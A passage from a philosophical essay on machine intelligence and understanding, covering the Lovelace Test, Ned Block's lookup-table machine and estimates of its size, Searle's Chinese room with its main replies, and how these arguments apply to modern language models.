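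A machine that makes choices using a roulette wheel is unpredictable. A machine that uses the digits of π is also unpredictable to an observer who doesn't know this, even though the digits are fixed. A judge who sees only the behaviour can't tell which method the machine uses, so unpredictability in a conversation doesn't even show that real chance is involved.

A wheel can also produce something that looks like stimulus-free speech. A programmer could give a program fifty remarks that suit almost any conversation about beans, such as the one about the grandmother who planted by the moon, and let the wheel decide when to make one and which. Each remark would fit the conversation without being triggered by anything in it, because the programmer chose remarks that fit almost anywhere and the wheel chose when to make them. Over a long conversation, the remarks would start to sound generic. Turing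 himself said that a random element does not address the main problem, which is how to program a machine to think.

If spontaneity means determining oneself by reasons, the wheel does not add to it and may reduce it. The neighbour advises waiting because the soil is wet. If her advice depended on a spin, she might have said to plant at once even with the same soil and reasons, and what she said would depend less on her judgement. Kant likewise refused to identify freedom with blind chance. In the 1950 paper, Turing mentioned that people sometimes say that a computer with a random element has free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

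Chance can still be useful to something that acts on reasons. Turing's example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can try numbers in order or at random, and either way it should stop at 81. The random picks only supply candidates, which the machine keeps or rejects by checking them. If there is any self-determination in such a process, it has to be in the checking.

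Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, agrees that quantum mechanics contributes randomness and not freedom. He attributes the impression of freedom to computation, since even a fully determined decision process can be unable to predict its own outcome without running to the end. He then proposes a test for whether a decision-maker will tend to believe that it has free will. The test is well suited to detecting that belief, but a machine could pass it and be mistaken in thinking itself free, as Kant thought a self-conscious automaton would be.

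### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried in 2001 to turn Lovelace's objection into a criterion. They thought that the Turing test encourages trickery, since programmers can pass it by fooling people, and that a better test would ask whether the machine's own designers can account for what it does. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

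1. A produces some output o.
2. A's producing o is not a fluke of faulty hardware, but the result of processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The first clause requires a product, such as a story or a proof, but sets no standard of quality. The clause about flukes excludes a poem that appears because a memory chip failed. It doesn't exclude a roulette wheel that is working as its designer intended, since the machine can spin it again. The last clause matters most because it replaces the ignorant observer, on whom Turing's remarks about surprise had relied, with the designer, H, who is the person least likely to be surprised. It also mentions the designer's resources, so H can't pass the machine merely because H is tired or in a hurry, as Turing had admitted to being.

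Whether a program passes the test then depends on what counts as explaining its output. If tracing how each step of the computation led to the next is enough, no ordinary program can pass. The designers of a language model, for example, could record every step behind a reply. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* quotes the philosopher Richard McDonough, who holds that it must be possible to explain any machine's output by "an engineering story about its insides". If he is right, all machines fail, so the test cannot distinguish one from another.

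If explaining instead means saying, in terms a person can follow, why the machine produced this reply and not another, then language models pass the test all the time. Nobody chose the numbers inside them one by one, and developers often cannot give such an account even of a dull reply. When Bringsjord and his colleagues wrote, designers could usually say which rule or stored fact had led to an output, so failure to explain one would have been remarkable. Such failure is now normal and no longer distinguishes an original sentence from a commonplace one.

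On this reading, the test also makes origination depend on what the designers know. If researchers worked out next year how a model had produced a certain poem, the poem would lose its originality even though its text had not changed. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, rejected the assumption that if we can explain something, it isn't creative. He argued that just because we can't explain creativity now doesn't mean nobody could ever imagine how it works. Fully explaining how the neighbour arrived at her advice would not show that the advice was someone else's.

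The lack of an explanation for a machine's output also does not show that the output was the machine's own. The gardener in Turing's example does not understand how seeds germinate, but nobody takes that ignorance as evidence that growing was the seed's own idea.

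## Ned Block's lookup-table objection, 1981

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as sensibly as a person, though its builders can explain every reply because they wrote them all in advance. He used it to argue that no ability to converse, however wide, amounts to thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had briefly sketched the idea in 1956, and Block turned it into an argument against the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could construct. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not how clever someone is. Something without any thought doesn't grasp what its words mean either, so his argument also applies to understanding.

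### Improving the definition

The crudest behavioural definition is that a thing is intelligent if it passes a Turing test it is actually given. This makes the test infallible, since by definition no unintelligent machine could pass by luck and no intelligent one could fail for an irrelevant reason. Block therefore revised the definition to require a disposition to pass, which a single lucky or unlucky session can't establish or rule out.

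Block then removed the judge from Turing's game. Turing had admitted that a thinking machine could lose, and Block added that some judges are too easily fooled. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are, so he required only that its replies be sensible. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming what was in dispute, but he granted the behaviourist that it could be done.

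A system can be intelligent without even being disposed to reply sensibly. Hilary Putnam had imagined super-Spartans, people who feel pain but have no disposition to wince, groan or complain. If such people are possible, pain is not a disposition to pain behaviour. Similarly, an intelligent machine might believe it was better off looking stupid, and an intelligent person who is paralysed cannot type. Block therefore replaced "disposition" with "capacity", meaning what a system could do if it had suitable motives and working outputs. His revised definition, which he called the neo-Turing Test conception, says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

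Super-Spartans do not refute this version, and neither do people who fake pain they don't feel. It is hard to see how anything unintelligent could fake intelligence perfectly, since pretending that well seems to take intelligence. Block designed his machine to fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

### The machine

Philosophers often call Block's lookup-table machine Blockhead. It works as follows:

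1. Take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only finitely many characters in that time.
2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A very large team does this in advance, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
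4. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block also described a tidier version, in which the team stores a tree. Each remark the judge could make leads to one prepared reply, and each reply branches into all the remarks the judge could make next.

Either version can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so both are intelligent by the neo-Turing definition, but Block thought such a machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compared the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his games are brilliant but aren't evidence of how well he plays.

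Block's objection differs from Lovelace's complaint that a machine can only do what people order it to do. Block allowed that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His objection also does not rest only on the replies having come from somebody else. If a cosmic accident had produced the same table, he wrote, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is match strings.

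### What the argument refutes

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, some ways of producing sensible replies, such as searching a list, do not count as thinking, but a machine need not think as we do to be intelligent. If we met Martians who traded with us and contributed to our journals, he argued, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains processed information differently.

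If that is right, the constitutive claim is false, because the machine is a possible case of the right behaviour without understanding. Giving the machine a body does not rescue the claim. Block argued that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, as a film camera does. Programmers could in principle list those inputs too, and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would act like a person in every situation by looking up each movement in its table.

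Block's objection does not refute functionalism, at least in the form that takes relations among internal states into account, because nothing in the table has the causal role that a belief has in a person.

The evidential claim also survives, because a machine that could exist only in principle barely changes how often sensible conversation turns up without understanding.

### How large the table would be

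Suppose the judge types 100 words in all and has ten plausible choices for each. The first word creates ten branches, the second splits each of those into ten more, and after 100 words there are 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could hold one branch, the machine would run out of atoms at the judge's 80th word.

Ten choices is a modest allowance. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, lets each of the 100 words be any of 10,000 and gets 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Block considered an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences available at each step, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that a judge who may type up to 500 characters at a time has about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at a single turn. Over fifty turns that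 comes to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branches. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which does not match his own figures, but no universe has room for either.)

Dennett based his reply on these quantities. In his mid-1980s essay *Can Machines Think?*, which shares its title with Mays's paper, he argued that nothing physically possible could pass a searching test by such a trick, and that people who imagine otherwise underestimate the task by orders of magnitude. In a searching test, each question builds on the previous answers, as in Turing's exchange about the summer's day, so a real team of writers would soon come to a question it had not prepared for.

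Block accepted that the numbers are huge, but answered that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible". A claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every possible case. Even if every gardener in a village owns a dog, being a gardener there is not the same thing as owning a dog, because there could be a gardener without one. Block added that the whole table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. How finely matter divides should not determine whether sensible conversation amounts to thought.

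Block and Dennett are both right, because Block's reply defeats the definition, while Dennett's shows that a long and searching conversation is still good evidence of thought. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who hold that Turing never offered a definition and needed his claim to be true only of the actual world. McDermott says he does not see what difference the possible worlds make. They matter if Turing was talking about evidence, because machines that cannot exist in the actual world are then not a serious alternative explanation of what a judge hears.

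Block also questioned Dennett's position on the actual world. He suggested that a smaller machine, combining a few stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and ramble. McDermott replies that tricks which save a lot of space are no longer mere tricks. If the judge gives his name and asks for it later, a pure table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name. A program can avoid this by storing the name, but then it is keeping track of something the judge said. McDermott argues that a few such devices would not shrink the table much, and that removing the rest of the branches would mean solving the hard problems of how language and knowledge work.

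### Does compression bring understanding?

A machine that cannot store every conversation has to produce most of its replies from something smaller than a full table of conversations. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants Block's logical point and then asks how long a test must last to expose a machine that relies on memory. He takes an estimate from physics that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and increases it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table covering all conversations of n bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so it exceeds that storage when n passes log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 670. English carries about five bits a word, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices, so the limit is around 140 words, less than a minute of talk.

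A machine with only part of the table might still pass by luck. Suppose it can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that its chance of doing so in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16). For 1,000 conversations, this limit is about 1 in 10²⁷.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that questions are picked at random. Real judges say hello, mention the weather and ask about favourite films, so a partial table covering popular questions would do far better than the calculation allows. Shieber's result therefore supports a test in which the judge tries to ask unusual questions much more strongly than one based on small talk.

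Choi says that a system memorises if its description must grow with the number of its outputs, and knows if a fixed description can produce unlimited outputs. For example, a multiplication table for the numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and needs more for every larger number, whereas the method taught in school fits on a page and works for numbers of any size. Choi scores systems by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the length of the description in bits. The lookup table for 100-word conversations scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

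This proposal is useful because a compact system must reuse its stored material. Whatever it holds about wet soil and rotting seeds has to serve for beans, for peas and for the judge's story about last spring. That begins to resemble the causal role a functionalist looks for in a belief, but the resemblance does not settle whether the system knows anything. A pocket calculator has a very compact method for arithmetic, and few people think it grasps what a number is. Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, calls a similar ratio of output to stored structure "operational consciousness", but the name does not turn a measure of efficient storage into a measure of consciousness.

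Block had already considered an amended definition, which he credited to Dennett, on which intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He pointed out that adopting it concedes psychologism, because it includes a condition on what happens inside. He also doubted that the condition was enough. A computer that worked out the path of every particle in your body could reply as you would without storing any conversations, and he thought it "arguably" not intelligent. That example is less convincing than the lookup table, because a functionalist can answer that such a simulation might reproduce the causal organisation of your thinking. John Searle, however, used his Chinese room argument to deny that running the right program could ever be enough for understanding.

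### Could the table itself be intelligent?

McDermott does not accept that Block's machine obviously doesn't think, though almost everyone who hears about it agrees that it doesn't. He first rules out a table written by people. If a crowd of actors records replies to everything the judge might say next, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is really talking to the actors, with a short delay. McDermott sees no point at which this stops being true as the actors work further ahead, whether by two remarks or by an hour. He concludes that using a table made this way is cheating, just as using a hidden radio would be.

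Block answered the comparison with a radio by arguing that the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never do. But even if McDermott is right, disqualifying the machine because of where its replies came from means accepting what Block set out to show, that the source of behaviour is relevant.

McDermott's positive argument starts from a hypothetical computer program instead of actors. The program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to have her beliefs, and in an hour it can pass through only finitely many states. An automatic procedure could rewrite the program so that each state it might reach becomes a separate point in a tree, with its reply attached. Programmers often transform code to make it faster, and nobody thinks this changes what the code does. McDermott therefore argues that if the original program was intelligent, we cannot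 dismiss the possibility that the resulting table is too.

The argument shows that "it's only a table" is too quick, but it does not show that the table thinks. In the original program, one belief about wet soil could affect thousands of different replies. In the tree, those effects are spread over countless separate points, and no single part of the machine produces them. Someone who defines a belief by its causal role has good reason to say that rewriting the program as a tree destroyed the belief. The table might instead be a record of what the program would have thought, much as the other table was a record of the actors.

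### Memorised text in language models

A language model is far too small to be Block's machine. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's reckoning, a table of that size could cover all conversations only up to about nine words, even if each reply took a single bit. Models hold much longer sensible conversations on subjects the judge chooses, so they cannot be looking up whole conversations.

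Language models can still look up parts of their answers, because they can repeat some passages of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur there many times. Shieber, in the post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), described the worry that a machine has merely memorised its answers as the best argument against such tests. With a language model, the worry applies to some answers more than others. If a judge asks for a famous sonnet and gets it, the model has probably done something close to what Block's machine does. The advice about beans is harder to classify, since people have given it many times in nearly the same words.

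A judge can make memorised text less useful by changing the question. Suppose she invents a plant whose seeds rot in dry soil and thrive in wet, says it has rained all week, and asks when to sow. Ordinary gardening advice would be to wait. If the model tells her to sow now and gives the right reason, it must have combined her rule with what she said about the rain instead of just repeating the usual advice. It might have done so with something like the neighbour's grasp of soil and seeds, or with a shallower pattern that happens to fit. To find out which, researchers have to vary the question further or examine what happens inside the model.

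## John Searle's Chinese room and intrinsic intentionality, 1980–2026

Block objected to only one way of producing sensible conversation, so a defender of machine understanding could answer that a better program would be enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no program is enough. He was arguing against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

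Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. The program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants.

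Searle then imagined doing the program's work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell it from Japanese. Someone passes him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters.
2. A third batch arrives with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives.
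3. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the shapes he hands back the answers. He knows none of this.
4. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

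To a reader outside the room, the two sets of answers are equally good, but Searle understands only the English stories. He argued that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

The thought experiment grants perfect behaviour, at least in written answers, so if Searle is right about it, the constitutive claim is false. He also aimed at more than Block did. Block showed that two systems can give the same replies by different methods, only one of which is intelligent. Searle, who said this was not his point, let his opponents choose any program, including one a functionalist would accept, and claimed he could follow it and still understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* accordingly describes the argument as an attempt to refute functionalism, especially the version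 that treats minds as information-processing systems.

### The argument without the room

In 1990, in *Scientific American*, Searle restated the argument as a derivation from axioms:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Form by itself (syntax) neither constitutes content (semantics) nor suffices for it.
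4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

SIUE's *Searle*, lecture notes on the article, treats the third axiom as a logical truth because one formal system allows infinitely many interpretations. A program that moves counters between numbered squares might be playing a board game or tracking grain in a warehouse, and its rules don't determine which.

Most defenders of strong AI could accept the first two axioms, so the argument depends on the third, and on the words "by itself". A program does nothing until a physical machine runs it, usually in surroundings that include people, cameras or other machines. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion and still hold that a running machine in the right surroundings understands. Searle himself allowed that a digital computer can think, since a brain can also be described as one, but he denied that anything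 thinks solely because it runs the right program.

### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley, Searle's own university, replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle also doubted that anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" would think that adding some bits of paper to a man who understands no Chinese could produce understanding.

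The memorising case is less decisive than it looks. Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand because it is part of the man and the man doesn't. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a person's heart can be the size of a fist when the person is not. The man's honest report that he understands nothing is good evidence about him but poor evidence about the process he carries out. He doesn't know what the process is for, and its output would include claims, in fluent Chinese, to understand.

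Searle replied to a version of this point too, arguing that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But Searle is describing only what the man knows about the symbols, so he assumes that there is no other knower, which is what the critics dispute.

Searle complained that the critics beg the question, since their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it runs a program and gives good answers. He is right that they haven't shown that it understands. But he offered the room as a counterexample to strong AI, which works only if nothing in the room understands. Each side must prove its own claim, and neither has, so strong AI is neither proved nor refuted.

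### Robots and water pipes

In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera and limbs for walking and hammering nails, so its symbols would have causes and effects in the world. Searle first answered that its proponents concede his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

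Searle was right that the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, so its defenders must explain why a causal link with hamburgers would make a symbol mean hamburger. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Searle's second answer, that the man inside the robot still wouldn't understand the symbols, is weaker. The reply is that the robot would understand, and the man's ignorance is no better evidence about the robot than it was about the room.

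The brain simulator reply imagines a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Its defenders asked how we can say that the speaker understands the story if the machine doesn't. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes seem to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce understanding.

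With the pipes, as with Leibniz's mill, we look for understanding among parts that are too small to show it, but no single synapse understands Chinese either. Searle has more to prove here than he did against the robot, because the simulation keeps every step, at the level of nerve firings, by which the speaker's brain gets from the story to the answer. He needs to identify what the simulation has lost, and he said it was the brain's causal powers.

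### Other minds

The other minds reply repeats the parity argument from Turing's answer about solipsism, that we should judge a computer and a person the same way if they behave the same way. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that understanding can't be merely a program and its output if these can exist without understanding.

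This is a good answer to the constitutive claim but not to the evidential claim, which Searle came close to accepting elsewhere in the same article. He considered a robot with a simulated human brain and behaviour just like a person's, and agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He said we do the same with dogs and apes because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. But he thought we would give up the attribution once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did.

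Searle was thus treating behaviour as evidence that later knowledge can overturn, much as Moor did. It is less clear whether discovering that the robot runs a program overturns it. Suppose neuroscientists could one day account for everything the neighbour says about beans by tracing her nerve cells. Nobody would conclude that she had never understood beans, because the nerve cells would be how she understands them. A defender of the robot can say the same about its program. Searle therefore needs a reason why discovering a program shows that there was no understanding, when discovering nerve cells does not. He can't take that reason from the behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

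### Three kinds of aboutness

Searle explained this in terms of intentionality. In 1980 he wrote that any intentionality computers seem to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he distinguished three cases, using thirst as his example.

A thirsty person is in a state that is about drinking, regardless of what anyone else thinks. This is intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty is describing the grass as if it had a desire. Searle regards this as-if intentionality as a figure of speech, not a kind of intentionality.

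On this account, the words "They'll rot" on a screen are about beans because English speakers understand them that way, whether the neighbour or a language model produced them. The neighbour also has a belief that is about beans regardless of how anyone interprets it. The model has no such belief, and people who say it "thinks" the soil is too wet are speaking as the gardener does about her lawn.

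The three cases are easy to tell apart in the examples, but the distinction doesn't supply a test for new ones. The computer scientist John McCarthy had remarked that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle responded, expressly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. Most people would agree with him about thermostats, but whether a system that converses as well as a person has beliefs is the question in dispute, and nobody can settle it by assuming the answer.

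### Causal powers and the luminous room

Searle held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, which brains cause as other organs cause lactation or digestion. He allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff, and that people might one day build a machine with a mind if it reproduced the relevant causes. But he argued that running a program doesn't reproduce them. He wrote that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

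Searle's comparison with simulated rain assumes that understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like calculation, which a simulation can carry out. Searle would say that even a calculator supports his view, because it prints "4" without any idea that "4" means 4. He may be right, but that is a separate judgement about what calculators lack, and the comparison with rain doesn't support it.

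The phrase "causal powers" also explains less than it seems to. Searle said that anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and called this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. It is trivial because the only power in question is the power to produce intentionality. Searle did not identify which property of nerve cells gives them this power, so nobody can check whether a computer chip has that property.

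Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who drew heavily on neuroscience, replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They constructed a parallel argument:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

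To illustrate the third premise, they imagined a man in a dark room waving a bar magnet up and down. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, proposed in the 1860s, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark because the man's hand moves only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second. A critic of Maxwell might have thought that the darkness refuted the theory. He would have been wrong about the third premise because he relied on how things looked in a case where the effect was far too weak to see.

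The Churchlands agreed with Searle that passing the Turing test is not enough for understanding, and they expected more from machines organised like brains than from conventional programs. They did not claim to have shown that programs suffice for understanding. They argued that whether form suffices for content is a question for research, which Searle's thought experiment cannot settle.

Searle answered that the luminous room analogy fails because light has a physical explanation from start to finish, whereas formal symbols have no causal power except to bring about the next step of the program. That is true of a program considered as an abstract list of instructions, but the Churchlands were asking about a running program, which is a physical process that can steer a robot or heat a room. Since Searle presented his third axiom as a logical truth, he needed to show that no such process could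 have content because of its organisation. The luminous room shows that the Chinese room can't establish this.

### Does computation depend on an observer?

Searle had earlier granted that computers have syntax and denied only that they have semantics. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he made the more radical objection that even syntax is not a physical property of anything. Physics describes the voltages in a computer, but a person has to count one voltage as a 0 and another as a 1.

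In 1980 Searle pointed out that a stomach also takes something in, transforms it and puts something out, so someone could describe digestion as information processing. In 1992 his example was the wall behind him. He thought it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If having a matching pattern is all it takes to run a program, the wall is running WordStar. Strong AI would then be too unclear to be false, because there would be no fact about which programs a brain or a computer runs until somebody chose an interpretation.

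The usual objection is that a program also determines what would happen if the input were different. Pressing another key changes what a word processor does next, but nobody can identify a part of the wall that works like a key. Choi makes a related reply to Hilary Putnam, who argued that every ordinary physical system implements every abstract machine of a certain simple kind. Relabelling a wall's states after the event doesn't make the wall produce different outputs for different inputs.

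Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem remained, since someone still has to assign the 0s and 1s. But engineers could swap the two labels throughout a computer's manual and the machine would run exactly as before, because relabelling doesn't change which of its states leads to which. A functionalist needs only that causal organisation, whether or not it is called "computation".

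### Dennett's stance and the two-bitser

Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of intrinsic intentionality altogether. He explained belief through the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she assumes that a chess computer will protect its queen, because she could never predict its moves from its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

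This comes close to the constitutive claim. Jonathan Bennett remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have "often intemperately" attacked the suggestion that intentionality is rooted in a stance we can choose whether to adopt. The suggestion makes Dennett's view sound more arbitrary than it is, because our choice to take the stance towards the chess computer doesn't determine whether the resulting predictions succeed.

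In a 1987 essay, Dennett used Searle's distinction against him with the example of a soft-drink machine, the "two-bitser". Its coin-tester enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight. We call the second case a mistake because the owners installed the machine to detect quarters.

Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where a drinks company chooses it because it accepts quarter-balboas. The mint had struck these coins from the same metal stock as US quarters, and coin-testers couldn't distinguish the two. The state that used to mean "quarter here" now means "quarter-balboa here", and accepting a US quarter has become the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle could agree with this, since it is a textbook case of derived intentionality.

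Dennett then asked the reader to imagine designing a robot to guard her while she hibernates until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots for centuries, so it needs to form its own plans, some of which might go against her interests. On Searle's view, its states would still have only derived intentionality, because it exists to serve her purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people similarly, as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve their genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

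He concluded that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, because their meaning depends partly on what evolution selected them for. He also concluded that where our evolutionary history fits two interpretations equally well, there is no deeper fact about which one is right.

Searle's natural answer is that natural selection can't be the source of derived intentionality, because selection has no intentionality to pass on. A French sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, whereas genes don't mean anything. Dennett raised this difficulty himself, asking how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He replied that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but still favours some designs over others for reasons that biologists can state. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound.

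Dennett's argument mixes two meanings of "derived". A child derives her life from her parents, but she is alive in her own right. Natural selection could likewise have produced creatures whose thoughts are about things without any interpreter, so the origin of our thoughts doesn't show that they depend on interpretation in the way the French sentence does. By the same reasoning, being built by engineers doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having intrinsic intentionality. Dennett failed to show that human intentionality is derived, but he did show that a machine's having been built by people is a bad reason for calling its intentionality derived.

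### Would anyone notice the difference?

A wider test would reveal differences between the man in the room and a Chinese speaker. If someone slips him a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, he will look up the characters and hand back a suitably alarmed reply, but he won't leave. If someone asks him in English what the last Chinese story was about, he won't know. We are so sure that he doesn't understand Chinese partly because we know he would fail such tests.

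Searle's robot would leave the burning building while the man inside it went on matching shapes. It is much clearer that the man doesn't understand than that the robot doesn't. If the robot does lack understanding, nothing it does shows this, so a behavioural test can't detect it.

Intrinsic intentionality could still affect behaviour. Searle could say that the neighbour's understanding causes her advice, while something else causes the same advice in a machine, just as petrol drives one car and a battery another. We can open the bonnet to see which kind of car we have, but Searle could offer no equivalent check for understanding, since he didn't know which property of the brain to look for.

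The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this point in a commentary published with Searle's 1980 article. Suppose surgeons replace your nerve cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would presumably go on talking as you do now, but if Searle is right and the chips lack the brain's causal powers, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said. No listener could tell when this happened, and you couldn't report it, because the chips would produce the same speech as before. Searle later accepted that a person's inner life might gradually disappear in this way while the behaviour continued.

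Searle would object that anyone who demands an observable difference already assumes Turing's standard. He called the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic", and thought that researchers mistook simulation for the real thing because they had never quite given up behaviourism. The objection is sound against anyone who argues that an unobservable difference is no difference, because each of us knows from experience what it is like to follow a story, and we don't learn this by watching ourselves answer questions.

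Yet someone can ask for an observable difference without holding that view. Searle said that computers do lack intentionality, not just that they might, so it is fair to ask for evidence. If the behaviour would be the same either way and nobody knows which physical property matters, the evidence has to come from the argument that programs can't suffice, which depends on the disputed third axiom.

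### Learning machines and the rulebook

Language models have reopened the argument because they are so unlike Searle's man with a book. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Kim argued that Searle's picture persuades us only because of two assumptions that were fair in 1980. The first is that somebody wrote the rules in advance for symbols with no systematic relations among them, so nothing in the book connects "mountain" with "river". The second is that the system has no access to what it is processing, just as the man can't tell a question about feelings from one about geography. Modern models learn their rules from data and form internal representations in which related things lie close together. Kim also cites experiments in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity.

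Kim claims only to show that an intuition about rulebooks may not carry over to learning systems, not to refute Searle. That limited claim is fair. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a man doing one operation a second would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. Nobody can picture this well enough to have an intuition worth much, and the luminous room is a reminder that speed can matter.

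Searle, however, had written that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to any computer simulation of the mind. He would have added the training procedure to the book, so that the man adjusts long tables of numbers after each mistake and still learns no Chinese. He had already responded to hopes for neural networks in 1990, when he imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers who each do the work of one node. He said that neither the people nor the gym understands Chinese. The systems reply applies to the gym as it did to the room, so learning changes how plausible each side's intuition is but does not settle the dispute.

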